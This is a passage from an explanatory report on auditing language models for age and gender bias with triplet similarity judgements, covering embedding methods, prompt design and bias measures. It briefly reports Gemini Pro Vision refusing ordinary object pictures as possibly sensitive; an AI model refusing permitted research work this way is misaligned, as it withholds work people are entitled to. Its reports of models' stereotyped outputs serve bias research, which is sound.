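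These estimates tend to overstate the uncertainty. If positions behave like simple averages, refits on 40% of the answers overstate the standard deviation of the full map by about 22%. The method detects only the effects of noise and of having too few triplets. Lohaus and colleagues point out that it can't reveal an unsuitable algorithm. It also can't show whether a different wording of the question would have produced a different map. With human respondents, an analyst should resample whole people instead of single triplets, because each person's habits affect all their answers.

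Another approach builds the uncertainty into the map. *Elliptical Ordinal Embedding* (Diallo and Fürnkranz, 2021) represents each item as an ellipse and learns the ellipse's position and width together. Contradictory answers about a word should make its ellipse wider. Learning the widths requires more data, on the order of $d^2 \cdot n \cdot \log n$ triplets, or about 5,200 for 175 items in two dimensions.

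However, the widths may measure more than uncertainty. Diallo and Fürnkranz keep the axes of all the ellipses parallel to the map's, so the squared distance between two ellipses is the squared distance between their centres plus the squared differences between their widths. The widths therefore work like two extra coordinates. The algorithm could use them to separate married people from unmarried ones, and a reader would mistake the difference for uncertainty. Refitting seems safer for an audit.

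### Rotation, reflection and scale

Triplets only compare distances, so a map predicts the same answers after any change that preserves the order of its distances. For example, an analyst can shift, rotate or mirror the whole map. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning of their own. If age runs from left to right on one map and from top to bottom on another, the two maps may still have identical distances.

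The overall scale is also arbitrary if the analyst has only the order of the distances. Jain and colleagues prove that enough noisy answers can reveal the true distances, but only if the analyst knows the exact formula that links distance to the probability of an answer. Under the logistic formula they use as an example, an answer given 75% of the time means the two squared distances differ by 1.1. Adding the same amount to every squared distance would preserve these differences, but the points would then no longer fit into the same small number of dimensions, so the limit on dimensions fixes the scale.

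Nobody knows the right formula for converting distances into preferences, for a person or a language model, and the choice matters a lot. With "widow" at a distance of 1 and "girl" at 2, the crowd kernel predicts a 75% preference for "widow". Stochastic triplet embedding, a popular alternative that uses the logistic formula, predicts 95% from the same positions. An auditor who can read a model's probabilities therefore knows the exact strength of each preference but not the distance it corresponds to.

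Raw distances from two models are therefore not comparable. Suppose a model's answers follow the logistic formula, and an auditor questions it at temperature 1 and again at temperature 0.5. A 75% preference at temperature 1 becomes a 90% preference at 0.5. Every squared distance must double to fit the second set of answers, so every distance grows by 41%, including the one between "adult" and "woman". Someone who compared the two distances might report an increase in bias, although the model and its ordering of the words are the same.

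Dividing one distance by another on the same map removes the scale, but not always the effect of temperature. Under the crowd kernel, with $\mu$ close to zero, a 75% preference means one distance is 1.7 times the other, while a 90% preference means it is 3 times the other. An auditor comparing models should therefore check that the models' answers are about equally consistent, or rely on the order of the distances instead of their ratios.

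Researchers often compare whole maps using Procrustes R², the share of variance in one map that another explains after the best rotation, scaling and shift. Studdiford and colleagues used it to compare their models with people. The measure pools all the items, so two maps can match closely overall and still put "adult" on opposite sides of the line between "man" and "woman".

### Whether similarity behaves like a distance

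The distance from "man" to "woman" on a map is the same in both directions, though people's similarity judgements may not be. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. He argued that a less prominent thing generally seems more similar to a prominent one than the reverse. Likewise, if people treat "man" as the default and "woman" as the special case, they may find a woman more similar to a man than a man to a woman.

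Tversky explained the asymmetry with features. In his model, the similarity of $i$ to $j$ is

$$s(i, j) = \theta f(i \cap j) - \alpha f(i - j) - \beta f(j - i)$$

where $f$ measures the total weight of the features that the two share, that only $i$ has, and that only $j$ has. People pay more attention to the features of the thing they are asked about, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Let $\theta$ and $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.5. Suppose that "man" and "woman" share features with a weight of 5, and that "man", as the more prominent category, has distinctive features with a weight of 3 against 1 for "woman". The similarity of "woman" to "man" is then $5 - 1 - 1.5 = 2.5$, and that of "man" to "woman" is $5 - 3 - 0.5 = 1.5$. No single distance can represent both numbers.

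One might expect a respondent like this to produce triplets that fit no map, but the asymmetry cancels out. If feature weights simply add up, then $f(i - j) = f(i) - f(i \cap j)$, and the model becomes

$$s(i, j) = (\theta + \alpha + \beta) f(i \cap j) - \alpha f(i) - \beta f(j)$$

A triplet judgement compares $s(i, j)$ with $s(i, k)$. The reference item's term, $\alpha f(i)$, is the same in both, so it doesn't affect the choice. Replacing it with $\beta f(i)$ makes the similarity symmetric (5.5 in both directions for "man" and "woman") without changing the answer to any triplet. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a respondent treats "man" and "woman" symmetrically.

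Triplets can also reveal that a respondent changes criteria with the reference item. Suppose the respondent judges "bride" to be more like "widow" than "girl", "widow" more like "girl" than "bride", and "girl" more like "bride" than "widow". The first answer makes bride–widow shorter than bride–girl, the second makes widow–girl shorter than bride–widow, and the third makes bride–girl shorter than widow–girl. No set of symmetric distances can satisfy all three, however many dimensions the map has. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers form such a cycle, so a respondent who answered at random would produce one 25% of the time. An auditor could count the cycles and check whether there are more than the noise in the model's answers would explain.

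Tversky also objected to the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points can't exceed a detour through a third. "Widow" may be similar to "bride" because of marriage and to "grandmother" because of age, while "bride" and "grandmother" have little in common. Triplets alone can't show that the rule fails either, because adding the same large enough amount to every distance makes the distances satisfy it without changing their order. The map may then need more dimensions, and a two-dimensional map could make "bride" and "grandmother" look more alike than the respondent thinks they are.

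A map can still show another kind of male default. On the map of UK adults, gender-neutral words such as "adult" lay on the male side. Seeing this only requires comparing two distances, from "adult" to "man" and from "adult" to "woman". To learn whether a model also treats "woman" as more similar to "man" than "man" is to "woman", an auditor would have to ask about each direction separately, for example with ratings, despite their problems.

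## Collecting triplet judgements from a language model

The 35 words that Colón and colleagues used form 19,635 triplets, because each word can be the reference item for 561 pairs of the other 34. One person would need about 22 hours to answer them all at four seconds a question, so researchers usually divide a sample of the triplets among many people. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), 18 people each answered 200 questions about a set of 30 words. The resulting map predicted 75% of held-out answers, which matched the average agreement between respondents. A language model can answer every triplet, so an auditor can collect a complete set from one respondent.

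### Every triplet in both orders

Models sometimes choose an option because of its position. The auditor should therefore ask each question twice, once with "widow" listed first and once with "girl" listed first, for a total of 39,270 questions. The odd-one-out version needs the same number, because the 35 words form 6,545 groups of three and each group has six possible orders. If a question and its answer take 50 tokens, the whole set takes about two million tokens, though a model that writes out its reasoning first would use far more.

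With a complete set, the auditor can also run some checks without a map. When "adult" is the reference, each of the other 34 words appears in 33 comparisons, so the auditor can rank the words by how many they win and see whether "man" ranks above "woman". The auditor can also check all 6,545 groups of three words for contradictory cycles. Measuring held-out accuracy still requires setting some triplets aside, and both orders of a triplet must go in the same set.

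### The question

The neutral prompt in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* is a good starting point. It has the model choose which of two items is most similar to the reference and "respond only with the name of the item exactly as written". An auditor could adapt it to "Which kind of person is more similar to a bride: a widow or a girl?" Asking about kinds of people should discourage the model from comparing spellings, and makes it clear that "kid" means a child. The question still leaves open what makes two people similar. An audit needs this openness because the map is supposed to show which differences the model uses when the prompt doesn't name one. *Cat, Rat, Meow* notes the same openness in its own task, where similarity could mean shared features or mere association.

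Some researchers add a definition of each item to the question. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* when they questioned ChatGPT-3.5 about objects. Definitions help with ambiguous words, but an audit should leave them out, because a definition of "bride" would almost certainly contain the word "woman", and the model would then read about gender in every question that included "bride".

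Du and colleagues also asked for the answer first and an explanation afterwards. A model generates its text in order, so reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models with prompts asking for an immediate choice and with prompts asking for step-by-step thinking. For the main map, the immediate choice seems better because it is closer to what Colón and colleagues asked of people and gives the model less opportunity to detect that the questions are about gender and adjust its answers. If the public mostly uses the model with reasoning switched on, the auditor should make a second map that way.

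Each question should start a new conversation, because language models can infer a rule from examples in the prompt. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* used 15 completed triplets as one way to steer a model's judgements. An auditor who asks a hundred questions in one conversation might steer the model by accident. If the model happens to choose by age in its first few answers, it may keep doing so because those answers are now in its prompt. The auditor should also switch off any memory of past conversations.

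### From answers to data

If the auditor can read a model's probabilities, one query per order is enough to measure a preference. Suppose the model gives "widow" a probability of 56% and "girl" 24%, with the remaining 20% on other openings, such as "Both". Among the valid answers, the preference for "widow" is 56/80, or 70%. The auditor should use the probability of the whole answer, not just its first token, because "grandmother" and "grandfather" may begin with the same token.

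The two orders then have to be combined. Suppose "widow" gets 90% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, which are odds of 9 and 0.25. If coming first multiplies an option's odds by a fixed factor, that factor cancels out in the geometric mean of the two odds:

$$\sqrt{9 \times 0.25} = 1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 mean a 60% preference for "widow". The position factor is $\sqrt{9 / 0.25} = 6$, so position affected these answers much more than similarity did. An auditor who asked only one of the two questions would have recorded a strong preference for or against "widow".

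Some commercial models don't provide answer probabilities. When a model reasons first, the probabilities of its final answer depend on the particular reasoning it wrote. In both cases the auditor has to sample answers and count them. The standard error for a 70% preference is 14 percentage points with ten samples and 5 with a hundred. Repeating all 39,270 questions a hundred times would be wasteful, because the map already combines many triplets about each word. It makes more sense to ask about every triplet once in each order and save the repetitions for comparisons that the audit will report individually, such as whether "adult" is more like "man" or "woman".

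The fitting algorithm can use preferences as well as single choices. If $q$ is the model's preference for "widow" and $p$ is the probability that the map predicts, the loss on that triplet becomes

$$-q \ln p - (1 - q) \ln (1 - p)$$

When $q$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when $p$ is also 0.5, which happens when "widow" and "girl" are equally far from "bride". A tie is therefore useful evidence about distance, and an audit should keep its ties. *Cat, Rat, Meow* dropped the 16 triplets on which people had split evenly, which was reasonable because it tested whether models choose the same option as most people. An audit can count an answer of "both equally" as half a choice for each option. It can treat a pair of answers the same way if the model's choice changes when the options swap places.

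### Answers that don't fit

A refusal differs from a tie because it gives no information about similarity. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which gave odd-one-out questions to models that process images, marked an answer as missing, not wrong, if its software couldn't interpret it. The software took the first whole number in a response as the model's choice. If a model ignored the format and began "Of the 3 people shown, 1 is the odd one out", this rule would count a vote for the third person. Software that looks for the first option mentioned would misread "Unlike a girl, a widow has been married" as a vote for the girl. The auditor should read a sample of the responses to catch such mistakes.

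Most models follow the format well enough. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, 11 of the 15 instruction-tuned models gave invalid answers to at most 7% of the questions, while the other four, all from the OpenELM family, never gave a valid one. But valid answers can still be uninformative. Only 4% of the smallest Qwen 2.5 model's answers were invalid, yet it agreed with the majority of people on just 44% of triplets, when guessing would give about 50%. Its hidden states matched the majority on 80%. A map of its answers would have been mostly noise and would have missed much of what the model had learned. To detect this, an auditor can use the attention checks from Colón and colleagues, in which one option is identical to the reference.

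Even a low overall refusal rate could distort a map of people if the model refuses mainly when a question compares, say, a child with an adult. The positions of the words for children would then depend on fewer answers, and those answers would come from unusually harmless questions. The auditor should therefore report the refusal rate for each word and test whether rewording the question gets answers to the same triplets.

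### Photographs

Colón and colleagues put photographs on the same map as words. An auditor can do the same with a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. The prompt could show two numbered photographs and ask which person is more like a bride. Du and colleagues showed Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 three pictures side by side and told it to focus on the object. An auditor could similarly tell the model to judge the person and not the photograph. The model may still match two pictures because both show a garden, so each word needs several photographs with varied settings.

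Asking about every triplet of words and photographs in both orders would take 5.3 million questions. A random sample of 26,000 triplets would be ten times the rough minimum for a two-dimensional map and more than twice what Colón and colleagues collected. The auditor should also map the words alone with the same vision-language model, because otherwise a difference between the two maps might come from the change of model rather than the photographs.

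Refusals are likely to be a bigger problem with photographs. Gemini Pro Vision refused some of Du and colleagues' questions on the grounds that the pictures were possibly sensitive, although they showed ordinary objects, so Du and colleagues replaced images. Photographs of children may well cause more refusals, and the replacements that a model accepts may differ systematically from the pictures it rejects, for instance by showing older children.

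### Two models, 4.7 million judgements each

Du and colleagues showed early on that language models can make triplet judgements at scale. They collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from each of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, matching the size of a human dataset. Each set covered 1,854 objects but only 0.44% of the possible groups of three. Newer models have since replaced both, but the work is still a useful test of the method.

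Du and colleagues used an alternative to ordinal embedding that gives each object a weight of zero or more on each dimension and keeps most weights close to zero. They kept 66 dimensions, the number already found in the human data. People could name most of them, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". For ChatGPT-3.5, 31 of the 66 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did. ChatGPT-3.5, which was given only the objects' names and definitions, lacked the dimensions for colour and shape that people used.

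To find out how well any map could predict the answers, Du and colleagues asked each model 1,000 of the questions 14 to 25 times each.

| Respondent | Held-out answers predicted | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

Guessing would give 33.3%, so all three sets of judgements had a good deal of structure. But the limits for the models are surprisingly low, given that Du and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01, at which a model with even a 60–40 preference should give the same answer almost every time. They used the same prompt for each repetition, but if that means only the same template, the objects may have appeared in different orders and the models may have been responding to position. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by recording the order of the options in every question.

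E and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, have since trained three Qwen3-VL models to imitate human judgements about these objects. The trained models chose the same odd one out as people on 56% to 57% of 453,642 held-out triplets, more often than the untrained versions did. This could make audits harder, because if developers train models on human triplets, a human-like map may show only that the model has learned to do the task as people do.

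### Seventy-seven models compared with people

The broadest evidence about the procedure comes from Studdiford and colleagues, who compared 77 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with people in a paper first posted in October 2025 and later revised. They used 128 objects, from "badger" to "tuxedo", and measured agreement as the Procrustes R² between each model's 30-dimensional map and a human one.

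Studdiford and colleagues calculated that they needed 31,288 triplets per model, and they collected 35,000 to leave a margin. To check whether the small set of objects affected the results, they also collected 1.2 million triplets about all 1,854 objects from two of the models. Agreement with people on the 128 objects did not change meaningfully for the better of the two models, and it changed slightly for the other, which was one of the smallest they tested.

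The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B had the highest R², 0.49, so its map still left about half of the variance in the human map unexplained. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of agreement, adding about 0.13 to R² after controlling for the other differences between models. The 18 highest-scoring models were all instruction-tuned. Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 0.14 to 0.46 with tuning, though a few models, such as Falcon 7B, scored lower after it.

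The results could mean that instruction tuning makes a model's concepts more human, or that it mostly teaches the model to answer the question. Some of the base models' scores are low enough to suggest the second. A rotation in 30 dimensions can be adjusted in so many ways that two unrelated random maps of 128 objects would have an R² of about 0.16 if every dimension mattered equally, and less if a few dominated. The base version of Gemma 3 27B may therefore have answered almost at random. *Cat, Rat, Meow* partly supports both interpretations. The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people about equally well before and after tuning (81% and 82%), while those of Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 66% to 79%. An auditor comparing maps should calculate the chance level for the number of words and dimensions involved, which is only about 0.04 for 35 words in two dimensions.

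General ability was not a reliable guide to agreement with people. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, correlated with R² at 0.74 across the models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9, had a less human-like map than some open models with much lower scores. FastText is a much older and simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. It also did notably well, so agreement with people doesn't require anything like understanding.

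None of the 128 items was a kind of person. The closest test to social concepts repeated the procedure with 213 words for emotions, such as "love", "dread" and "alienation". Instruction tuning again predicted agreement with people, and the effect was larger than for objects. This suggests that the procedure works for abstract words, but emotions have no age or gender, so the test can't show how models would arrange "bride" and "grandfather". Studdiford and colleagues also found that models agreed less with people about words with several meanings, which is a reason to be careful with "senior" and "minor".

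### Whether instructions change the map

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, also led by Studdiford, tested whether a model can judge similarity by a dimension named in the prompt. The items were 46 round objects (25 artefacts and 21 fruits and vegetables), with similar ranges of size in both groups. Three instruction-tuned models judged 2,500 triplets under each of three prompts. One prompt told them to compare the items by kind, another by size, and a neutral one named no dimension.

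Under the neutral prompt, the models mostly chose by kind. Telling them to use size changed their answers, and worked much better than altering their hidden states directly. The maps changed less predictably. The table gives the correlation between each model's map and the map built from the judgements of people who used the relevant dimension.

| Model | Kind: neutral prompt | Kind: prompt names kind | Size: neutral prompt | Size: prompt names size |
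|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

When asked to judge by size, only the largest model produced a map that was clearly more like the human size map, while Qwen's map became less like it. A model can therefore follow an instruction in many individual answers without arranging the items as people do under the same instruction. These models are small by current standards, and each triplet appeared in only one order, so the items' positions may have affected the results.

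An audit could use the same design with age and gender. The neutral prompt would produce the main map, and prompts that name age or gender would produce two further sets of answers. Many of these questions have a correct answer. For example, "toddler" is closer in age to "infant" than to "grandfather". Suppose a model answers nearly all such questions correctly when the prompt names age, but its neutral map separates the words almost entirely by gender. The auditor could then conclude that the model can compare the words by age but gives age little weight unless the prompt names it. If the model does poorly on these questions even when the prompt names age, the neutral map may reflect missing information about age or difficulty with the task.

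## What a map of age and gender words can reveal

A map of 35 words contains 595 distances, so an auditor who searches it for signs of bias will almost certainly find some. Choosing a few quantities in advance makes chance findings less likely. The four below measure how much gender matters compared with age, whether neutral words are closer to male words than to female ones, whether male and female words are further apart in old age, and whether female words are placed at younger ages than male ones. An invented map of seven words shows how to calculate them.

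| | Male | Female | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | "boy" (−0.4, 0) | "girl" (0.4, 0) | |
| Grown-up | "man" (−0.6, 2) | "woman" (0.6, 1.5) | "adult" (−0.6, 1.5) |
| Old | "grandfather" (−0.8, 4) | "grandmother" (0.8, 4) | |

Gender runs from left to right here, and age from bottom to top. On a real map they could run in any direction, so the formulas use distances between words or directions calculated from the words.

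### The weight of gender relative to age

Let $m_a$ and $f_a$ be the male and female words for age $a$. The gender weight is

$$W = \frac{\text{average distance between } m_a \text{ and } f_a}{\text{average distance between words of the same gender and different ages}}$$

The three gender gaps in the example are 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6, which average 1.23. The average distance between ages is 2.68, so $W$ is 0.46. On average, changing a word's gender moves it a little less than half as far as changing its age.

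The result depends heavily on the choice of words. Removing the grandparent words raises $W$ to 0.60, even though the other words stay in the same positions. An auditor can therefore compare two models, or a model and a person, only by using the same word list for both.

No one seems to have published a value of $W$ for a language model. The nearest evidence comes from *Whose Norms?* (2026), in which models weighed cultural obligations against the preferences of people in short descriptions. Changing a person's age affected the answers more, on average, than changing their gender, and changing the country affected them most. The models often justified the age differences by citing respect for older people, but they rarely mentioned gender in their reasons. However, age is obviously connected to norms of respect, so it might matter less in a question about similarity.

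### Whether neutral words lean male

"Adult" applies equally to men and women, so one might expect it to lie equally far from both words. For a neutral word $n$ with counterparts $m$ and $f$, the male lean is

$$M = \frac{d_{nf}^2 - d_{nm}^2}{d_{mf}^2}$$

This is 1 if the neutral word coincides with the male word, −1 if it coincides with the female word, and 0 if it is equally far from both words. In the example, "adult" is 0.5 from "man" and 1.2 from "woman", which are 1.3 apart. Its male lean is $(1.44 - 0.25)/1.69 = 0.70$, or 70% of the way from the midpoint to "man". The plain distance from "adult" to the midpoint, 0.65, is less useful, because a word can also be far from the midpoint because of age rather than gender.

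Neutral words lay on the male side of the UK adults' map, and written English has a similar lean. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used word vectors computed from more than 630 billion words of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", were more similar to words for men than to words for women, by about 0.47 standard deviations. The result was similar when they excluded words such as "man" and "he", which can refer to people in general.

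Image models can have the same default. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP, an early model that matches pictures with text. CLIP scored the caption "a photo of a person" higher than captions naming a gender for about 27% of pictures of men and 15% of pictures of women. It also had a default age, scoring "person" higher than captions naming an age for 59% of pictures of people in their thirties, but 7% of pictures of people over 70.

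When chatbots invent people, however, they often make them female. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that ten models typically made 65% to more than 80% of the characters in their stories female. In German, according to *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four of eight models favoured female characters and four favoured male ones when the prompt contained no stereotype. Claude chose a woman 93% of the time. Inventing a character is a different task from judging similarity, and developers may have trained models to write about women more often. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that "adult" will sit closer to the male words on a current model's map.

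A word could also lean male because it is abstract. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, found that more abstract terms had more masculine associations in all 12 models they studied. "Adult" is arguably more abstract than "bride", so it might lean male partly for that reason. Abstractness probably explains little of the lean, because the average correlation for single words was only about 0.09.

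### Whether the gender gap grows with age

The gap ratio compares the distance between the genders in old age and in childhood:

$$R = \frac{d(\text{grandfather}, \text{grandmother})}{d(\text{boy}, \text{girl})}$$

The example gives $1.6/0.8 = 2$, so the gender gap doubles. The gap also widened with age on the UK adults' map.

Averaging several pairs at each age is better. "Grandfather" and "grandmother" are family roles while "boy" and "girl" are not, so a difference between the two gaps might come from ideas about families rather than age. Adding "old man" and "old woman" would help.

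Wolfe and Caliskan's results suggest that a single ratio can miss part of how age and gender interact. CLIP was more likely to give gender labels to girls and young women than to boys and young men, but less likely to give them age labels. After 40, women were more likely than men to get an age label. Pictures of women also became more similar to one another with age, and faster than pictures of men did. CLIP may therefore have treated older women as more alike than older men, a difference $R$ would not detect.

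### Whether female words lie younger

The last quantity needs a direction for age. The auditor can draw a line from the midpoint of "boy" and "girl" to the midpoint of "grandfather" and "grandmother", and measure how far along it "man" and "woman" lie. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $L$ is the length of the line, the youth gap is

$$Y = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_{\text{man}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{woman}}) \cdot \mathbf{u}}{L}$$

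where $\mathbf{x}$ is a word's position. In the example, "woman" lies 0.5 below "man" on a line of length 4, so $Y$ is 0.125. A positive value means that the female word lies younger.

Defining the line with gender-neutral words, such as "child" and "elder", would be riskier. Suppose "child" lies halfway between the genders but "elder" coincides with "grandfather". The line from "child" to "elder" then tilts towards the male side, so "woman" would appear 0.06 younger than "man" even if both words were at the same height.

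A youth gap can also distort the male lean. On the example map, "man" is closer to the old end than "woman", so a gender-neutral word at (0, 2.5) has a male lean of 0.44 only because of its age position. The auditor can prevent this by removing the age direction from all positions before calculating $M$.

### Women and youth in images, text and CVs

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence about a youth gap, drawn from nearly 1.4 million images and videos. The researchers searched Google and Wikipedia for pictures of up to 3,495 kinds of people, such as doctors and neighbours, and human coders judged each face's age and gender. Women appeared younger than men on both sites. The coders' mistakes can't fully explain this, because the gap also appeared among celebrities with known ages.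 Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In sales, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, but Google Images showed men as older. The gap tended to be larger for occupations with higher status and earnings, though the correlations were weak (about 0.1).

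For text, Guilbeault and colleagues used the internal vectors of the 2019 model GPT-2 Large to place the same 3,495 categories on two scales, from female to male and from young to old. They defined the ends of each scale with 50 pairs of sentences, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl". Categories that leaned male also tended to lean old (correlation 0.87). Eight other models, including GPT-4, gave similar results. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault argues that finding the pattern in text, where there are no faces to look at, suggests it is part of how people categorise one another.

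This correlation shows that roles such as "chairman of the board" lean both male and old, whereas the youth gap on a map, $Y$, compares "woman" directly with "man". A correlation as high as 0.87 may also mean that the two scales partly measure the same thing, as they would if the age scale tilted towards men. Guilbeault and colleagues got similar results with other ways of building the scales, so this overlap is less likely to be the whole explanation.

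Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether pictures affect people's beliefs. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for pictures of people in various occupations, while a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. Participants who chose a picture of a woman then estimated the average age in that occupation as 1.75 years lower than the control group did. Those who chose a picture of a man estimated it as 0.64 years higher. The researchers report a difference of 5.46 years between women's and men's pictures, but the two differences from the control group add up to only about 2.4 years.

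Finally, they had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names. The names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. On average, the women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100. It scored older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. Each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points between the ages of 30 and 60. ChatGPT had written the CVs itself, and they could differ in more than age and gender, so the scores don't show how it would treat otherwise identical applicants. The test dates from June 2024, and newer models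 may behave differently.

### When a difference counts as bias

"Grandmother" is female by definition, so a model that separates it from "grandfather" is reflecting what the words mean. The gap between them is not evidence of bias. This is an objection to any audit that treats separation by gender as a problem in itself.

Research on bias in vectors avoids the problem by separating words defined by gender from other words. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, used pairs such as "mother" and "father" to find a gender direction in 19 models that convert text into vectors, then checked where occupations such as "nurse" fell along it. Uriot treats the bias results as unreliable if the direction separates the defining words poorly, meaning that a random male word has less than an 80% chance of falling further towards the male end than a random female one.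 An audit could use the same check, since the position of "adult" means little on a map that doesn't separate "grandfather" from "grandmother".

A difference on the map is a better candidate for bias when the words' definitions don't explain it. For example, definitions give no reason for "adult" to be closer to "man" than to "woman", or for "woman" to be closer than "man" to words for young people. But calling such a difference a bias still requires a standard for where the words should be.

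**Symmetry** means that swapping the genders leaves the map's distances unchanged. "Adult" is then as far from "man" as from "woman", and "girl" is as far from "woman" as "boy" is from "man". The table shows what this implies for each quantity.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Value required by symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Gender weight, $W$ | 0.46 | Any |
| Male lean of "adult", $M$ | 0.70 | 0 |
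| Gap ratio, $R$ | 2 | Any |
| Youth gap, $Y$ | 0.125 | 0 |

Swapping the genders can't change the gender weight or the gap ratio, because the distance from "man" to "woman" is the same in both directions and the distances between ages in $W$ are averaged over both genders. We therefore can't use symmetry to call either quantity biased, whatever its value.

Testing for symmetry needs no outside data, but it assumes that the paired words are true counterparts, which "girl" and "boy" may not be. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research that people at universities and at work are more likely to call women "girls" than to use the equivalent for men. A map might therefore place "girl" at an older age than "boy". Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Uriot cites studies in which methods of removing bias from vectors, including one that makes neutral words equally distant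 from gendered ones, hid the bias rather than removing it.

**Facts about the population** could also be the standard. About half of all people are women, which supports a male lean of zero for "person". The census data support a youth gap of zero for people at work. Facts and symmetry may conflict for older people, because women in the US live longer than men and an accurate map might therefore put "grandmother" slightly older than "grandfather". This standard assumes that similarity should follow statistics. The auditor also has to decide which population to count, and no statistic gives the correct value of $W$ or $R$.

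**A human map** gives a value for all four quantities, but using it as the standard assumes that people are a good example to follow. If neutral words lean male on the human map, a language model with the same lean would pass, while one that put "adult" exactly halfway between "man" and "woman" would fail. A human map is better for testing whether a model differs from people than whether it is fair.

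### Which people to compare with

Maps built from human judgements also differ from person to person. Colón and Rogers (2023), in *Yours and Ours*, showed 71 people photographs of 36 faces that varied in race, gender and expression. Each person judged 1,012 triplets, enough to build a separate map for each of them. The maps fell into four groups, each with a different arrangement of the faces. Each person's own map predicted their held-out answers better than other people's maps did. But the task was to pick the face with the most similar expression, so the groups may reflect different ways of reading expressions more than different ideas about gender.

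In their 2025 study, Colón and Rogers let participants use any criterion. Besides the group whose map reflected neither age nor gender, they found one in which a face's position predicted its gender with 94% accuracy but its age with only 70%. In a conference poster about similar pictures, Colón, Peplinski and Rogers report that the map for all participants together still reliably distinguished race, gender, age, setting and time of day. A model that ignored age would differ from this average, but so do some people.

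Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared models of what form these differences take. One assumed that everybody judges alike, another let people weight the same dimensions differently, and more flexible ones let people reverse a dimension or have their own views of particular items. Higashi tested the models on people whose answers were not in the training data. For the odd-one-out judgements from *A View From Somewhere*, personal weights estimated from 20 answers raised accuracy from 59% to 65%. Allowing reversals helped very little for most sets of faces, but it did help with artworks.

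If the same is true of words for people, and age and gender are among the shared dimensions, the choice of respondents matters mainly for $W$. Giving gender twice the weight would stretch the whole map in that direction and roughly double $W$. If the auditor removes the age direction before measuring the male lean, the other three quantities would barely change, because each compares distances in the same direction. An auditor would therefore do better to compare a model's $W$ with the range across many personal maps than with a single average. Nobody seems to have tested the assumption with words, and people from different cultures might also disagree about the other three quantities.

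### What the map leaves out

A map made only from age and gender words can't show whether a model associates men with engineering, women with warmth or older people with incompetence. These associations can also lie along a direction that isn't on the map. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write messages about energy and climate change for audiences of different ages and genders. In the main test of 1,320 messages, those for men had a higher ratio of certainty words, such as "will" and "must", to hedges, such as "might". In a smaller test of 48 messages, those for people over 65 contained many more words of warmth.

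Islam found that messages for women and for older people tended to be warmer, while those for men and for younger people tended to be more assertive. The models' tone towards women was thus more like their tone towards older people, whereas Guilbeault and colleagues found that models associate women with youth. A map that put "woman" close to "girl" would not show this similarity in tone. Islam did not analyse combinations of age and gender, so the results don't show whether older women got the warmest messages.

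Adding words for traits would make such associations measurable, and they may be stronger for one gender than the other. In the web text that Bailey and colleagues studied, words for women were more similar to stereotypically female traits than to stereotypically male ones, while words for men were about equally similar to both. An auditor who checked only the words for men would have missed the stereotype.

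Adding 20 occupations to the 35 words raises the number of triplets from 19,635 to 78,705, and asking each in both orders takes about 157,000 questions. The map would probably also need more dimensions, because occupations differ in other ways, such as pay and education. If the auditor kept only two dimensions, these differences could also shift the positions of the age and gender words.

The same formula for the male lean works for occupations, but the choice of standard matters more. If 80% of engineers in a country are men, a symmetry standard still requires "engineer" to lie halfway between "man" and "woman", while a standard based on employment statistics would allow it to lean male.

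## Whether a model's judgements are stable

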